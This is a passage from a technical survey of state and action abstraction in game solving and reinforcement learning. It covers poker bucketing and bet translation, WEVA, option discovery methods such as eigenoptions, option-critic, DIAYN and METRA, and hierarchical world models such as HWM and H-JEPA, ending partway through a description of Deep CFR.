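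In the same 40-card game and with equal storage, Embedding CFR reached clearly lower exploitability than the bucketing methods. In this comparison, though, KrwEmd did only about as well as the two older methods it had outperformed in its own paper. The experiments used different solvers and lengths of training, so it is unclear how much remembering the past helps. Embedding CFR also has limited theoretical support, since the proof that regret falls covers only the case where a single advisor acts for every hand.

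### Choosing bets and translating them

Grouping cards into buckets doesn't reduce the number of possible bets, so a solver may also consider only a few bet sizes, such as half the pot, the pot and all-in. It must then decide how to treat any other bet an opponent makes. Sandholm calls this translation step a significant weakness, because an opponent who chose bet sizes cleverly could heavily exploit even the best programs of the time.

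Suppose an opponent bets x, which falls between two sizes A and B in the abstraction. Ganzfried and Sandholm proposed treating the bet as A with probability

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)),

and as B otherwise, with all bets measured in pots. The formula satisfies five conditions they thought any translation should meet. For instance, a bet that is already in the abstraction stays as it is, and a small change in x never causes a sudden jump in the response. Choosing in proportion to plain distance meets all five too, but it works badly when A and B are far apart. If A is the pot and B is 99 times the pot, a bet of 50 pots lies exactly halfway, so the simple rule treats it as a pot-sized bet half the time. The formula gives that a probability of 1/51, or about 2%, and treats the bet as all-in the rest of the time. Most leading teams in the annual computer poker competition had adopted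 the formula by 2015.

Later programs could avoid much of the translation by adding the opponent's actual bet to the game tree and solving that part again during play. They still had to choose which of their own bets to consider. RL-CFR, a method by Li and colleagues, learns that choice. It always allows folding, calling and going all-in, and a neural network proposes up to three more bets based on the public information. For each proposed bet, the network outputs two numbers between −1 and 1. If the second is negative, the program leaves that bet out. Otherwise, the first number x gives a size of 2.5(x + 1) pots, so −0.6 means a bet of one pot.

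During training, the program solves the current part of the game twice with CFR, once with the proposed bets and once with standard bets of half the pot, the pot and twice the pot. The network's reward is the difference in expected payoff between the two solutions. Reinforcement learning thus chooses the abstraction and leaves the strategy to CFR, which can compute the mixed strategies that poker requires.

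Across 600,000 hands, RL-CFR beat a program with the standard menu by 64 ± 11 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Professionals often aim for 50 against a weaker player. RL-CFR also beat Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 computer poker competition, by 84 ± 17. It won by 23 ± 28 against a program with six bet sizes and by 21 ± 26 against one that tried three different menus and kept the best. Those last two margins could be due to chance, but RL-CFR needed only two thirds and one third of the computing time, respectively. The results clearly show that it can find a good small menu with little computing time, though people still set the number of bets and the range of sizes.

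### When a finer abstraction plays worse

In 2009, Waugh and colleagues showed that a strategy computed in a finer abstraction, with more buckets or more bets, can be more exploitable in the real game than one computed in a coarser abstraction. Sandholm's explanation is that the abstraction also restricts the opponent.

A made-up game shows how this can happen. You have a safe action that always pays 0 and a risky one that wins 1 if your opponent plays left and loses 10 if your opponent plays right. The solver's model leaves out the opponent's option to play right. When the model includes only your safe action, the solver chooses it and you cannot lose. If someone refines the abstraction by adding the risky action, the solver chooses that instead, because it always wins in the model. A real opponent then plays right, and you lose 10. With no opponent, adding options could not lower the best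 available result.

This cast doubt on the whole approach, and researchers have answered in several ways. The first answer comes from experiments in large poker games, where programs using finer abstractions have generally won more against other programs. In limit hold'em, where researchers could calculate the perfect counter-strategy, such programs were also less exploitable.

Another answer is to abstract one player at a time. Fu, Yin and colleagues solved one game in which only player 1 used buckets and another in which only player 2 did, then combined the two bucketed strategies, so each strategy had faced an unrestricted opponent. The methods ranked the same as when both players used buckets, which suggests that the problem had not distorted their results. The solver must still store one player's side of the game in full, so this approach doesn't help when even half the game is too large.

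Theory can bound the error that an abstraction introduces. In *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds*, Kroer and Sandholm describe how these bounds have improved. All of the bounds require merged situations to have similar payoffs and similar probabilities for the cards still to be dealt. An early bound could grow with the number of information sets, which made it useless for large games. A later one grew only with the height of the game tree. In 2014, Kroer and Sandholm proved a bound for abstractions with perfect recall in which the error from differing payoffs doesn't grow with the size of the game.

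These bounds limit only the worst case, so they are compatible with what Waugh and colleagues found. If the bound on exploitability is 10 for a coarse abstraction and 5 for a finer one, the actual exploitability could still be 2 with the coarse abstraction and 3 with the finer one.

The bounds also share a condition that the best practical abstractions don't meet. When a program merges two situations, each outcome of one must correspond to an outcome of the other that the player reaches through the same series of abstract situations and actions. Imperfect-recall card buckets, like those in Libratus, break this rule. Kroer and Sandholm's 2018 framework covers such abstractions and breaks down the error exactly, but a program can calculate this breakdown only for a strategy it has already computed. To get a guarantee in advance, they need a weaker version of the condition, and their counterexample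 shows that in some games no similar technique works without it. They also proved the first bounds for approximate equilibria of the abstract game, which are usually all that a solver can compute.

The theory gives better guarantees for finer abstractions, but it gave none for the abstractions used by the programs that beat the professionals. Kim and Sandholm note that the algorithms with guarantees don't scale well.

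### Needing the answer to find the abstraction

Two hands belong in the same bucket if a good player would play them alike and expect similar results. But that depends on the equilibrium, which the buckets are meant to help compute. Merging a single agent's states when their Q-values are equal has the same problem. Bucketing by expected hand strength avoids it by ignoring the betting, so it can't account for how a hand affects the betting.

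Sandholm suggested in 2015 that programs could alternate between abstracting a game and solving it, using each result to improve the other. Li and Huang (2026), in *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, found that a very rough equilibrium is enough to guide the abstraction. They ran CFR on three games without any abstraction and ranked the hands by expected value at various points in the run. After only 10 iterations, the ranking had a correlation above 0.996 with the ranking after 50,000 iterations, where 1 would mean an identical order, even though the strategy was still orders of magnitude more exploitable than it would become.

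Their method, warm-up expected value-based abstraction (WEVA), has four steps:

1. Run W iterations of CFR on the full game and take the average strategy.
2. For each hand, compute the expected value under that strategy at every decision point.
3. Multiply the values by weights that fall with depth (5 for the first decision, then 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on), and use k-means++ to group hands with similar lists into K buckets.
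4. Solve the bucketed game with T iterations of CFR.

The values at later decisions matter because two hands with the same overall value may need to be played differently. On a board with the seven, nine and queen of hearts and two cards of other suits, a player with the ace of hearts and the two of spades has a weak hand but knows that the opponent can't have the ace-high flush. That makes bluffing more attractive than with another hand of similar strength. Unlike a measure of strength alone, WEVA can separate the two hands.

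Li and Huang tested WEVA on three games. The first is the last betting round of two-player no-limit hold'em, with 1,081 possible hands. In the second, each player's two cards count on two separate boards, and the winners of the boards split the pot. The third has 500 abstract hands and no cards, and a random draw decides who wins for each pair of hands and each way the betting can end. They compared WEVA with equity (the chance of winning if the players show their cards) and with hand rank. The table gives exploitability in thousandths, averaged over ten random deals of each game, after 2,000 iterations of a fast version of CFR. Lower is better.

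| Game and number of buckets | Equity | Rank | First-decision value only (W = 50) | WEVA, W = 10 | WEVA, W = 50 | WEVA, W = 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold'em, 20 | 5.31 | 5.41 | 5.15 | 4.84 | 4.92 | 5.02 |
| Hold'em, 50 | 3.34 | 3.37 | 3.23 | 2.79 | 2.61 | 2.44 |
| Hold'em, 200 | 1.89 | 2.02 | 2.20 | 2.02 | 1.71 | 1.43 |
| Two boards, 20 | 9.83 | 16.88* | 10.53 | 8.04 | 7.91 | 7.62 |
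| Two boards, 50 | 5.64 | 2.72* | 4.94 | 1.90 | 1.86 | 1.69 |
| Two boards, 200 | 1.81 | 0.58* | 2.87 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Random, 20 | 31.00 | – | 43.63 | 22.84 | 25.13 | 24.17 |
| Random, 50 | 27.85 | – | 35.54 | 13.81 | 14.11 | 14.40 |
| Random, 200 | 16.85 | – | 7.84 | 2.88 | 2.87 | 2.84 |

*Separate rank on each board.

In ordinary hold'em the gains are modest. With 200 buckets, 10 warm-up iterations gave a slightly worse result than equity, and it took 500 to cut exploitability by 24%. Poker players have been refining their idea of hand strength for a long time, and it evidently captures most of what matters there. The gains are much larger in the other two games, where the same number of buckets and 10 warm-up iterations reduced exploitability by 80% compared with equity in the two-board game and by 83% in the random one. A second version of CFR gave similar results overall. In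 the column for the first decision, buckets based only on a good overall ranking often did worse than equity, so such a ranking isn't enough.

The extra cost depends on the settings. One warm-up iteration handles every hand, while one iteration of the bucketed game handles only K buckets, so the overhead is

W × (number of hands) / (T × K).

With 10 warm-up iterations, 1,081 hands, 2,000 solving iterations and 200 buckets, the warm-up adds 10,810 / 400,000, or about 2.7%, to the solving computation. Li and Huang say the warm-up adds almost no computation when there are few buckets, but by the same formula it adds 27% with 20 buckets. The best hold'em result used 500 warm-up iterations, which add 135% with 200 buckets. Even then, the total is less than half the computation needed to run 2,000 iterations on the full game.

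The more serious limit is memory, because the warm-up runs on the unabstracted game and the whole of no-limit hold'em doesn't fit. WEVA also needs a complete list of each player's possible private information, which must not change during play. It therefore avoids the circularity only in games that CFR could already work on without buckets. It saves time there, but the exploitability tables don't show how much, because they don't include a run that spends the same computation on the full game. Li and Huang propose using WEVA inside a larger solver. When play reached a new part of the game, the solver would do a short warm-up there and bucket the hands. That could extend the method to full hold'em, but they haven't tested it yet.

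### Games without hand strength

Most of these methods rely on features that only make sense in poker. In the two-board game, a single ranking of hands gave an exploitability of 72.6 thousandths with 20 buckets, more than seven times what equity gave, because a hand can be strong on one board and weak on the other. Rewriting the feature for two boards reduced this to 16.9, but someone had to know the game well enough to do it. WEVA doesn't require that knowledge for games within its limits. Another option is to train a network on the whole game without explicit abstraction, as Deep CFR does.

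Kim and Sandholm borrowed word embeddings from language processing. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. They treated each action, including the deal of a card, as a word and records of play as the text, then clustered the resulting lists with k-means. When they applied the technique to chess games between experts, the program received each move as an arbitrary symbol. Yet for a pawn capturing on the last rank and becoming a queen, the seven moves with the most similar lists were all captures, and most involved a pawn promotion.

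Kim and Sandholm tested playing strength in a one-card poker game with a 256-card deck. Clusters based on the embeddings generally led to less exploitable strategies than random clusters, and the gap widened as the number of clusters grew. But the embedding-based clusters did worse than the simplest poker method, which sorts the cards by strength and divides them into equal groups. In a second, slightly larger poker game, they used general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google to embed the cards' written names. These embeddings also beat random grouping but almost always lost to sorting by strength, perhaps partly because they encode a card's suit even where it is irrelevant.

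The experiment with 256 cards is also circular. Its text consisted of a billion hands played with an equilibrium strategy, so Kim and Sandholm had already solved the game they wanted to abstract. They acknowledge this problem and suggest using records of human play, which exist for chess and poker but not for most games.

*Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) presents LAMIR, a program that learns the abstraction together with the game itself. Like MuZero, LAMIR learns from simulated games to predict the result of each pair of actions, then plans with that model instead of the rules. In games with hidden information, planning has to cover every situation that fits what both players know, and there may be far too many. LAMIR therefore trains a network to represent them with a fixed number of abstract information sets per player,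 and assigns each real information set to the closest abstract one. During play, it runs CFR a few moves ahead in this small learned game.

Kubíček and Lisý tested LAMIR on Goofspiel, a bidding game with cards, in a version where players don't see each other's bids. In the largest version, with 15 cards, some decisions involve more than 10¹⁸ possible states. With information sets grouped by which actions are legal, LAMIR won 80% of these games against RNaD, a method that trains a policy network through self-play and doesn't plan ahead. Grouping them by what a trained policy would do lowered the win rate to 62%. With 10 cards, though, the policy-based grouping did better, winning 62% of games compared with 54% for the grouping by legal actions. A person still has to choose the basis for the grouping, and there is no established rule for choosing it. LAMIR also can't yet model chance events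 such as the deal of a card, which rules out poker, and it doesn't reduce the number of actions. For many games, including Stratego, its abstractions lose information that players had earlier, so CFR is no longer guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

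## Agents built to discover their own multi-step actions

In nearly every method so far, a person decided what the abstraction had to preserve, whether that was reward, Q-values or the strength of a poker hand. The second view leaves that decision to the agent. Its best-known advocate is Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning and one of the inventors of options. In the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argues that over decades of AI research, building human knowledge of a domain into programs helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computation, mainly search and learning, did better in the long run. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton adds that the lesson doesn't rule out complicated algorithms, as long as they improve with more computation rather than more human input.

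Sutton and his former student Javed also give a reason why abstractions in particular should come from the agent. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. Every agent therefore has to approximate, and the right approximation depends on the part of the world it is in. Javed points to elite athletes, who often have private names for very specific movements that nobody outside the sport would think of. Sutton said at MIT in May 2026 that an agent has to discover its abstractions while it is running (The Tech, 2026).

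On this view, people should supply only the discovery mechanism. That mechanism also contains human knowledge, but about learning rather than about doors or poker hands. A proponent of general training could reply that it is still built by hand and that more computation may make it unnecessary too. The case for including one therefore depends largely on how well the proposed mechanisms work.

### Sutton's cycle and LeCun's hierarchy

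Sutton's own proposal is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes an agent whose parts all learn continually. Each weight in its networks has its own learned step size, so that most weights barely move when something new comes in and old knowledge survives. The agent creates abstractions in five steps, which MIT CSAIL lists in an announcement of a talk by Sutton. For a robot in a building, they might look like this:

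1. The agent creates a new feature, such as a signal that is high when it stands in a doorway.
2. It sets itself the subproblem of making that feature high.
3. It learns to solve the subproblem, which gives it an option for going to a doorway.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way.
5. It plans with the model, treating the whole walk as one step.

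The "knowledge" in the name is what the agent learns from following its options until they stop, according to galtay's notes on the talk.

An agent that rewards itself only for reaching the doorway will learn the shortest route, even if that route crosses a patch of floor where it loses reward. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton et al., 2023) proposes subtasks that keep the original reward and add a bonus that depends on a feature of the state when the option stops. Suppose the bonus is 5, and the robot can take a four-step route with penalties totaling 6 or an eight-step route with none. Ignoring discounting, the short route is worth −1 and the long one 5, so the robot learns the detour. In the paper's experiments, models of such options were more useful for planning than models of options that ignore the reward along the way.

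The full cycle is still a plan. Sutton and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, in 2026 and hope to implement the architecture there. In the Sequoia Capital podcast, they call continual deep learning almost the most important step, because it would make the others possible. To create features, they propose to keep adding randomly initialized units to the network and use ordinary training to test which ones are useful. Sutton says they have "a vision and inklings" of how the rest could work.

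Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, also wants agents that plan with a learned model at several levels, but he has a different idea of where the levels come from. In *World Models*, the slides of a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) gives the example of a trip from a New York office to Paris. The top level of the model predicts in large steps and measures the remaining distance to Paris. It might predict that the first step ends at the airport. Reaching the airport then becomes the subgoal for the level below, which plans to go down to the street and take a taxi.

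Each level is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which turns an observation into a code and learns to predict the code of a later observation, so it never has to reproduce pixels. Training can leave unpredictable details out of the code. Predictions about the distant future can include fewer details, so higher levels, which predict further ahead, should end up more abstract. LeCun advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of this kind of planning, and to use it only for corrections when a plan's outcome differs from the prediction. Reward is central to Sutton's approach, and an OaK agent practises each option until it has a skill it can keep, whereas LeCun's agent can compute new subgoals every time it plans.

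MuZero learned its own model of Go and planned with it, which makes it an obvious exception to Sutton's claim in the podcast that the field has no example of an agent that does both. Javed's narrower claim, that no agent does this with abstractions it discovered itself, is harder to dismiss. Researchers have been proposing ways to discover such abstractions for over two decades, and they disagree about what an agent should look for.

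### Places that many routes pass through

One of the oldest methods is to look for bottlenecks, such as a doorway between two rooms or a key that opens the next level of a video game. The agent first explores and records which states lead to which. It treats the states as nodes of a graph, scores each node, and makes the highest-scoring ones its subgoals. It then trains one policy per subgoal, with a reward for reaching it. Each policy becomes an option that can start anywhere and stops at a bottleneck.

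Klissarov and colleagues describe several ways to score the nodes. An early one gives higher scores to states that are common on successful attempts and rare on failed ones. Another finds the weakest set of connections whose removal would separate the start from the goal. A third uses betweenness, which counts the shortest paths between other states that run through a given state. If a pair of states has several shortest paths, each counts as a fraction.

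A doorway cell joins two square rooms of four cells each. It connects to one corner of each room, the near corner, and the far corner is diagonally opposite. Within a room, the robot moves between cells that share an edge. The table gives each cell's betweenness, counting every pair of cells once. The last two columns are for eigenoptions, another method that uses the same graph.

| Cell | Betweenness | First eigenvector | Second eigenvector |
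| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left far corner | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Left side cells (two) | 3 each | 0.91 each | 0.37 each |
| Left near corner | 15.5 | 0.64 | −0.73 |
| Doorway | 16 | 0 | −2 |
| Right near corner | 15.5 | −0.64 | −0.73 |
| Right side cells (two) | 3 each | −0.91 each | 0.37 each |
| Right far corner | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

The doorway scores highest because all 16 pairs with one cell in each room connect through it. But the corners next to it score almost as high, so an agent that accepts every state scoring above 15 would train three nearly identical options.

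The designer of a bottleneck method assumes that a good option leads to a place that many routes must pass through. An advantage is that bottlenecks depend on the layout and not on the reward, so if someone moves the goal within the second room, the robot still has to go through the doorway. The weakness is that these methods rely on a graph, which nobody can write out for a robot with a camera. Some also require the agent to solve the task several times before they can find a bottleneck.

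### Directions across the whole space

Eigenoptions, which Machado and colleagues introduced in 2017, use the graph in a different way. The starting point is a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Its simplest form is

L = D − A,

where A has a 1 for every pair of connected states, and D has the number of connections of each state on its diagonal. An eigenvector of L assigns a number to every state. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues change as little as possible between neighbouring states, so they describe the broadest structure of the space. The very first has the same value everywhere and is of no use. In the two-room graph, the next two have eigenvalues of about 0.19 and 1.27, and these are the ones in the table.

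The first of them separates the rooms. Its values are positive on the left, negative on the right and zero in the doorway. The agent turns an eigenvector e into an option by rewarding itself for each move from s to s′ with

r(s, s′) = e(s′) − e(s).

If the robot starts in the right far corner and heads left, its six moves earn rewards of about 0.09, 0.26, 0.64, 0.64, 0.26 and 0.09. The option stops in the left far corner, where no further move would earn a positive reward. Reversing the eigenvector's sign gives an option that goes to the right far corner. The other eigenvector, with its sign reversed, gives an option that goes to the doorway, so the method also finds the bottleneck.

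A good option here carries the agent a long way through the state space, so that it explores faster. A robot that picks a random available move at every step needs 40 moves on average to get from one far corner to the other, while a robot following the option needs six.

In large problems, the graph is again too big to build explicitly, but neural networks can approximate its eigenvectors. Training gives similar values to observations that occur close together in time and keeps the learned functions from duplicating each other. Klissarov and Machado used this approach in 2023 to learn options for 3D navigation and for Atari games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is known for its rare rewards. Most of these training objectives assume that the agent can sample evenly from the whole state space, which it can't do before it has explored. A common fix is to alternate between using the current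 options to reach new areas and re-estimating the eigenvectors.

Standard eigenoptions also ignore reward, so one of them might lead through a dangerous area. Klissarov and colleagues describe a 2025 variant by Tse and colleagues whose measure of closeness takes reward into account. Its options explore quite differently when part of the environment has negative rewards.

### Letting the task reward shape the options

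In Bacon, Harb and Precup's option-critic (2017), the designer chooses the number of options. The agent then adjusts each option's policy and stopping rule to increase its reward on the task itself, without separate subgoals.

The update for the policies is close to ordinary policy learning. Within an option, the agent makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than expected. The update for stopping is the new part. Suppose the agent arrives in state s′ while following option o, and let β be the probability that the option stops there. The value of arriving is

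u(o, s′) = (1 − β) q(s′, o) + β v(s′),

where q is the value of continuing with o and v is the value of choosing an option afresh. Raising β changes u at a rate of v − q. The agent should therefore stop more often wherever a fresh choice is worth more than continuing. If continuing is worth 7.8 and a fresh choice 8, the gradient pushes β up.

In Four Rooms, a standard grid test, Bacon and colleagues found that agents with learned options adapted better than agents without options when the goal moved. In some of their experiments, the options also tended to stop at bottlenecks, although the objective has no term for bottlenecks.

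The options often collapse, so that either each one lasts a single step or the agent uses one option for the entire task. The formula helps explain the first case. If the agent always chooses the best option available, a fresh choice can never be worth less than continuing. The gradient can then push β up but never down, and small errors in the estimates are enough to make options shorter and shorter. More fundamentally, primitive actions are sufficient to solve any MDP, so a collapsed agent can earn as much reward as one with useful options, and the objective does not favor either.

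The usual fix is to penalize the agent for switching options by an amount c, called the deliberation cost. The agent then ends an option more often only if v − q is greater than c. With c = 0.5, the option worth 7.8 would continue, because switching gains only 0.2. But someone has to choose c for each environment. If c is too low, the options still shrink, and if it is too high, one option may never end. Klissarov and colleagues consider a general solution an open problem.

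In 2019, Harutyunyan and colleagues tried another repair, a stopping rule that makes each option end in as small and predictable a set of states as possible. Feudal methods go further by giving the lower level its own reward. A "manager" network sets subgoals, and a "worker" network earns reward for moving towards them. In one version, HIRO, the subgoal is a desired change g in the current state s, and the worker's reward is the negative distance between s + g and the state it reaches. The worker therefore loses reward if it ignores the subgoal. However, both networks learn at the same time, so the same subgoal may produce different behaviour a thousand steps later, and HIRO has to relabel old experience to compensate. The manager also depends on the task reward, and may set poor subgoals for a long time if that reward is rare.

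### Skills that are easy to tell apart

An agent can also look for options before it has any task. In *Diversity Is All You Need* (DIAYN), Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) start from the idea that a set of skills is useful if an observer can tell which one the agent is using by looking at the states it visits. Formally, DIAYN maximizes the mutual information between skills and states, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. Training repeats four steps:

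1. The program picks a skill z at random, say from a set of four, and keeps it for an episode.
2. The agent acts using a single policy that receives both the state and z.
3. A second network, the discriminator, learns to guess z from the states the agent visited.
4. The policy learns from the reward log q(z | s) − log p(z), where q is the probability the discriminator gives to the right skill and p is the chance of picking it.

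With four equally likely skills, a discriminator that does no better than chance gives the right skill a probability of q = 0.25, and the reward is zero. The reward rises to about 1.28 at q = 0.9 and reaches its maximum, about 1.39, at q = 1. DIAYN also adds a bonus for random actions, so that the skills don't become too rigid.

The main problem is that the reward stops increasing once the skills are perfectly distinguishable. In a room of ten by ten cells, four skills that go to the four corners earn the same as four that stay in neighbouring cells near the middle, apart from the bonus for random actions. In a robot with many joints, a slightly different pose for each skill may be enough to tell them apart. Klissarov and colleagues note that methods of this kind tend to learn skills that cover only a small area. Skills can also have effects that are hard to predict, which makes it difficult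 to plan with them. A related method, DADS, therefore rewards skills for having predictable outcomes as well as different ones.

METRA, by Park, Rybkin and Levine (2024), repairs the first problem by measuring how far apart the results are. It replaces the divergence inside mutual information with a Wasserstein distance, the measure that bisimulation metrics use. In practice, a network φ gives every state a code, and the codes of consecutive states may differ by at most 1. Each skill is a direction z in the space of codes, and its reward is

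r(s, s′) = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

A single step can't change the code by more than 1, so an agent can earn a large total only by reaching states many steps away. Opposite corners of the ten-by-ten room are 18 steps apart, so the corner skills now earn more than the ones in the middle. The reward has the same form as the eigenoption reward, with a learned direction in place of an eigenvector. From camera images, METRA learned varied ways of moving for a simulated four-legged robot and a humanoid, which earlier methods of this kind had not managed.

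METRA is based on the assumption that skills matter if they lead to states that take many steps to reach. This suits locomotion, but a later task may require pressing a light switch, which changes the state in one step. A skill isn't necessarily useful because it reaches a distant state or because it is easy to distinguish from other skills.

### Cutting demonstrations into pieces

A program can look for multi-step actions in recordings of someone doing the task. Kipf and colleagues (2019) designed CompILE to do this without labels marking where each segment ends. One network reads a whole demonstration, picks a likely end for the first segment and summarizes that segment in a code, then repeats this for each later segment. A policy network receives the current state and the current segment's code, and is trained to reproduce the demonstrated actions. During training, a boundary can be spread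 over several positions, with some weight on each, so that gradient descent can adjust it.

Suppose a person walks down a corridor of five cells to fetch a key, then returns through the same cells to a door, and the recorded state shows only the position. If the whole recording has a single code, every cell appears twice under that code, with opposite moves. The policy can do no better than give each move a probability of one half, so encoding the ten moves takes ten bits. If the program cuts the recording at the key and gives each part its own code, the policy can predict every move. Choosing one of four possible codes takes two bits, and specifying the position of the cut takes three or four. The total is about 8 bits with the cut and 12 without it.

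CompILE is a variational method, meaning it optimizes a bound that balances these two quantities. It assumes that a good option is a stretch of behaviour that a short code can explain. The balance matters for the same reason as the deliberation cost in the option-critic. With no penalty or limit on codes, one code could describe a whole demonstration, or every action could have its own. The designer guards against this by setting the number of segments and their expected length in advance, so part of the structure is still designed by hand.

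After training, each code works as a skill that a reinforcement learning agent can choose in a new task. Kipf and colleagues found that this helped the agent in their grid world when rewards were rare. But someone has to collect the demonstrations, and the skills are limited to those the demonstrators used. A more recent design, the metacontroller, searches for similar segments in the internal activations of a trained network.

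### No agreed target, and a bill to pay

Doorways, far corners, distinguishable states and compressible recordings are all proxies for the designer's actual goal, an agent that learns or plans better. The overview by Klissarov and colleagues, updated in 2026, concludes that what makes a temporal structure good is still unclear. The formal connection between these proxies and an agent's overall performance is mostly missing, and options that are ideal for one task can do serious harm in another. For example, the option that leads to a far corner speeds up exploration of the two rooms, but a robot following it would walk straight past a goal in the doorway.

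A few researchers have tried to optimize the benefit directly. Jinnai and colleagues (2019) defined the best set of at most k options as the one that minimizes the number of steps a standard planning algorithm needs to find good values. They proved that finding this set is NP-hard, even when the problem is small, deterministic and fully known. They gave approximation algorithms with guarantees, but only for options that start in one particular state and end in another. In 2025, Ivanov and colleagues minimized the average distance from any state to any other, which suits an agent that will face many different goals in the same environment. This is also NP-hard, but they found efficient approximations. Both approaches have a clear objective, but they work on a known graph of the environment, which a learning agent doesn't have at the start.

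Discovery also has to pay for itself through reuse on later tasks. If discovery takes C steps of experience, and a new task takes F steps for a flat agent and H steps for one with options, the investment pays off after

C / (F − H)

tasks. With C = 50,000, F = 10,000 and H = 6,000, the agent breaks even halfway through its thirteenth task. If poorly matched options make new tasks take 11,000 steps, it never does. These figures are invented, but few papers provide the real ones, and a comparison that starts counting after the options are ready leaves out the main cost.

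Long options save computing time because the agent makes fewer decisions, but the agent reacts more slowly when conditions change. Klissarov and colleagues therefore suggest judging a hierarchy by its final performance together with the experience and computation it needs. They also expect agents to need less of both if they draw on existing knowledge, such as recorded data or language models, which can propose subgoals or write skills as code. Part of the benefit of hierarchy might also be available with fewer resources, since Nachum and colleagues traced most of that benefit in their tasks to better exploration.

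### Tests on robots and longer tasks

The strongest recent results come from LeCun's side of the argument. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from researchers at Meta and several universities, introduces HWM, a method that learns from unlabelled recordings without reward. One model predicts the near future from individual actions. A second predicts further ahead from macro-actions, which are short codes that a network learns for whole stretches of movement. To reach a goal image, the program searches for macro-actions whose predicted result matches the goal. It takes the first predicted state as a subgoal, searches for individual actions that lead there, carries out the first few, and plans again.

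HWM was tested on a real robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it somewhere else, given only a picture of the result. It succeeded in 70% of trials with a cup and 60% with a box, while a flat planner with the same low-level model failed every time. To pick up a cup, the arm often has to move away from its final position first. A planner that tries to get closer to the goal picture at every step won't make that move, but adding a subgoal in between removes the problem.

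HWM's advantage also grows with the length of the task. In a simulated task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, HWM succeeded 89% of the time and the flat planner 84% when the goal was 25 steps away. At 75 steps, the figures were 61% and 17%. HIQL, a hierarchical reinforcement learning method, succeeded 20% of the time at that distance. In the two simulated settings, HWM needed up to three or four times less planning computation for the same success rate.

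In the paper, learned macro-actions also worked better than hand-made summaries, such as the overall movement of the gripper. But people still chose the number of levels (two), how far ahead the upper level could look, and how many numbers would describe a macro-action. Both levels also share the same codes for states, so the upper level plans with all the detail the lower level needs.

In *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026), every level learns its own codes. Each level takes its input from the one below and predicts twice as far ahead. A second term in the training objective spreads the codes out, to keep the network from making prediction trivial by giving every state the same code. During planning, the lower level converts its predictions into the upper level's codes to check whether it is reaching the subgoal.

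In Zhang and colleagues' hardest navigation test, a simulated four-legged robot must get through a maze that it sees only in images. A flat planner reached the goal in 18% of trials, while a three-level H-JEPA reached it in 73% and used less computation to plan. The improvement could have come from dividing the task into shorter subproblems or from the coarser codes at higher levels, so they tested each separately. A flat planner that measured progress in the third level's codes succeeded in only 22% of trials. A three-level planner that used the same codes at every level, as HWM does, succeeded a little over half as often as H-JEPA. The robot evidently needed both the shorter subproblems and the coarser codes.

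The codes became more abstract at higher levels in this maze. Probes could still recover the robot's position from those levels, but the position of its legs became harder to recover. The program's designers had not specified that the legs were a detail. Training dropped them because they move back and forth many times while the robot's position changes slowly, which makes them hard to predict far ahead.

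This barely happened in other tasks. In the recordings of robot manipulation, the fastest part of the state changed less than twice as fast as the slowest, and the second level kept nearly everything. The mechanism evidently relies on a difference in speed, which is another proxy for what matters to a task. A fast, unpredictable event such as a slipping cup could matter more than anything slow, and the training objective includes no reward signal from which the program could learn this.

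More levels don't always help, either. In the block-pushing task, a two-level H-JEPA did at least as well as the flat planner, but a three-level one did badly, probably because it had too little data. Each training clip has to fit within one recording, and the recordings were short, so the three-level model could use only 58% of the transitions available to the flat one, and a four-level model only 14%. In the maze, too, a fourth level lowered the average success rate to 63%.

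Subgoals can also fail because they describe situations that can't occur. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that most planning agents that generate their own targets will pursue impossible ones without checking. Zhao added a network that learns to judge whether the agent can reach a target, and rejecting the targets it judged unreachable clearly improved several kinds of agent.

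These results weaken Javed's claim that no system plans with abstractions it discovered itself. H-JEPA learned what information to keep at each level, and it works out its own subgoals. But people still set the number of levels and the length of each step, so the program never discovers that walking to the doorway is one action and opening the door another. It also stops learning once training ends, and Sutton considers that the most important thing to change.

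## Training a network on the whole problem without an explicit abstraction

The third view is that agents may not need designed buckets, options or levels. A neural network has far fewer weights than a large problem has situations, so it can't store a separate answer for each one, and what it learns in one situation also changes its answers in others. If training leads it to share answers between the right situations, this sharing serves as an abstraction that nobody had to design. The network can also adjust the sharing as it learns, whereas a program that computes buckets in advance would already need a good strategy to determine which hands to group together.

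### A network in place of buckets

Deep CFR, the method introduced in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, applies this idea to poker. Instead of storing CFR's regret totals in a table, it trains a network to predict them from the player's cards and the betting so far:

1. The program samples the game by playing through parts of it thousands of times for one player. It tries every action at that player's decisions, but follows only one randomly drawn action at the opponent's decisions and one random card at each deal. Both players choose by regret matching, with the networks' predictions in place of stored regrets.
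2. At each of the player's decisions, it records the regret for every action. If calling is worth 2 chips, folding is worth −1 and the current strategy is worth 1, the regrets are +1 and −2.
3. It adds these samples to a memory and trains a new network from scratch to predict them. The memory holds samples from all iterations, so the network learns an average that is proportional to the running total. Later iterations count for more.
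4. CFR's guarantee applies to the average strategy, so the program also records the strategies it uses along the way. At the end, it trains a second network to reproduce their average.

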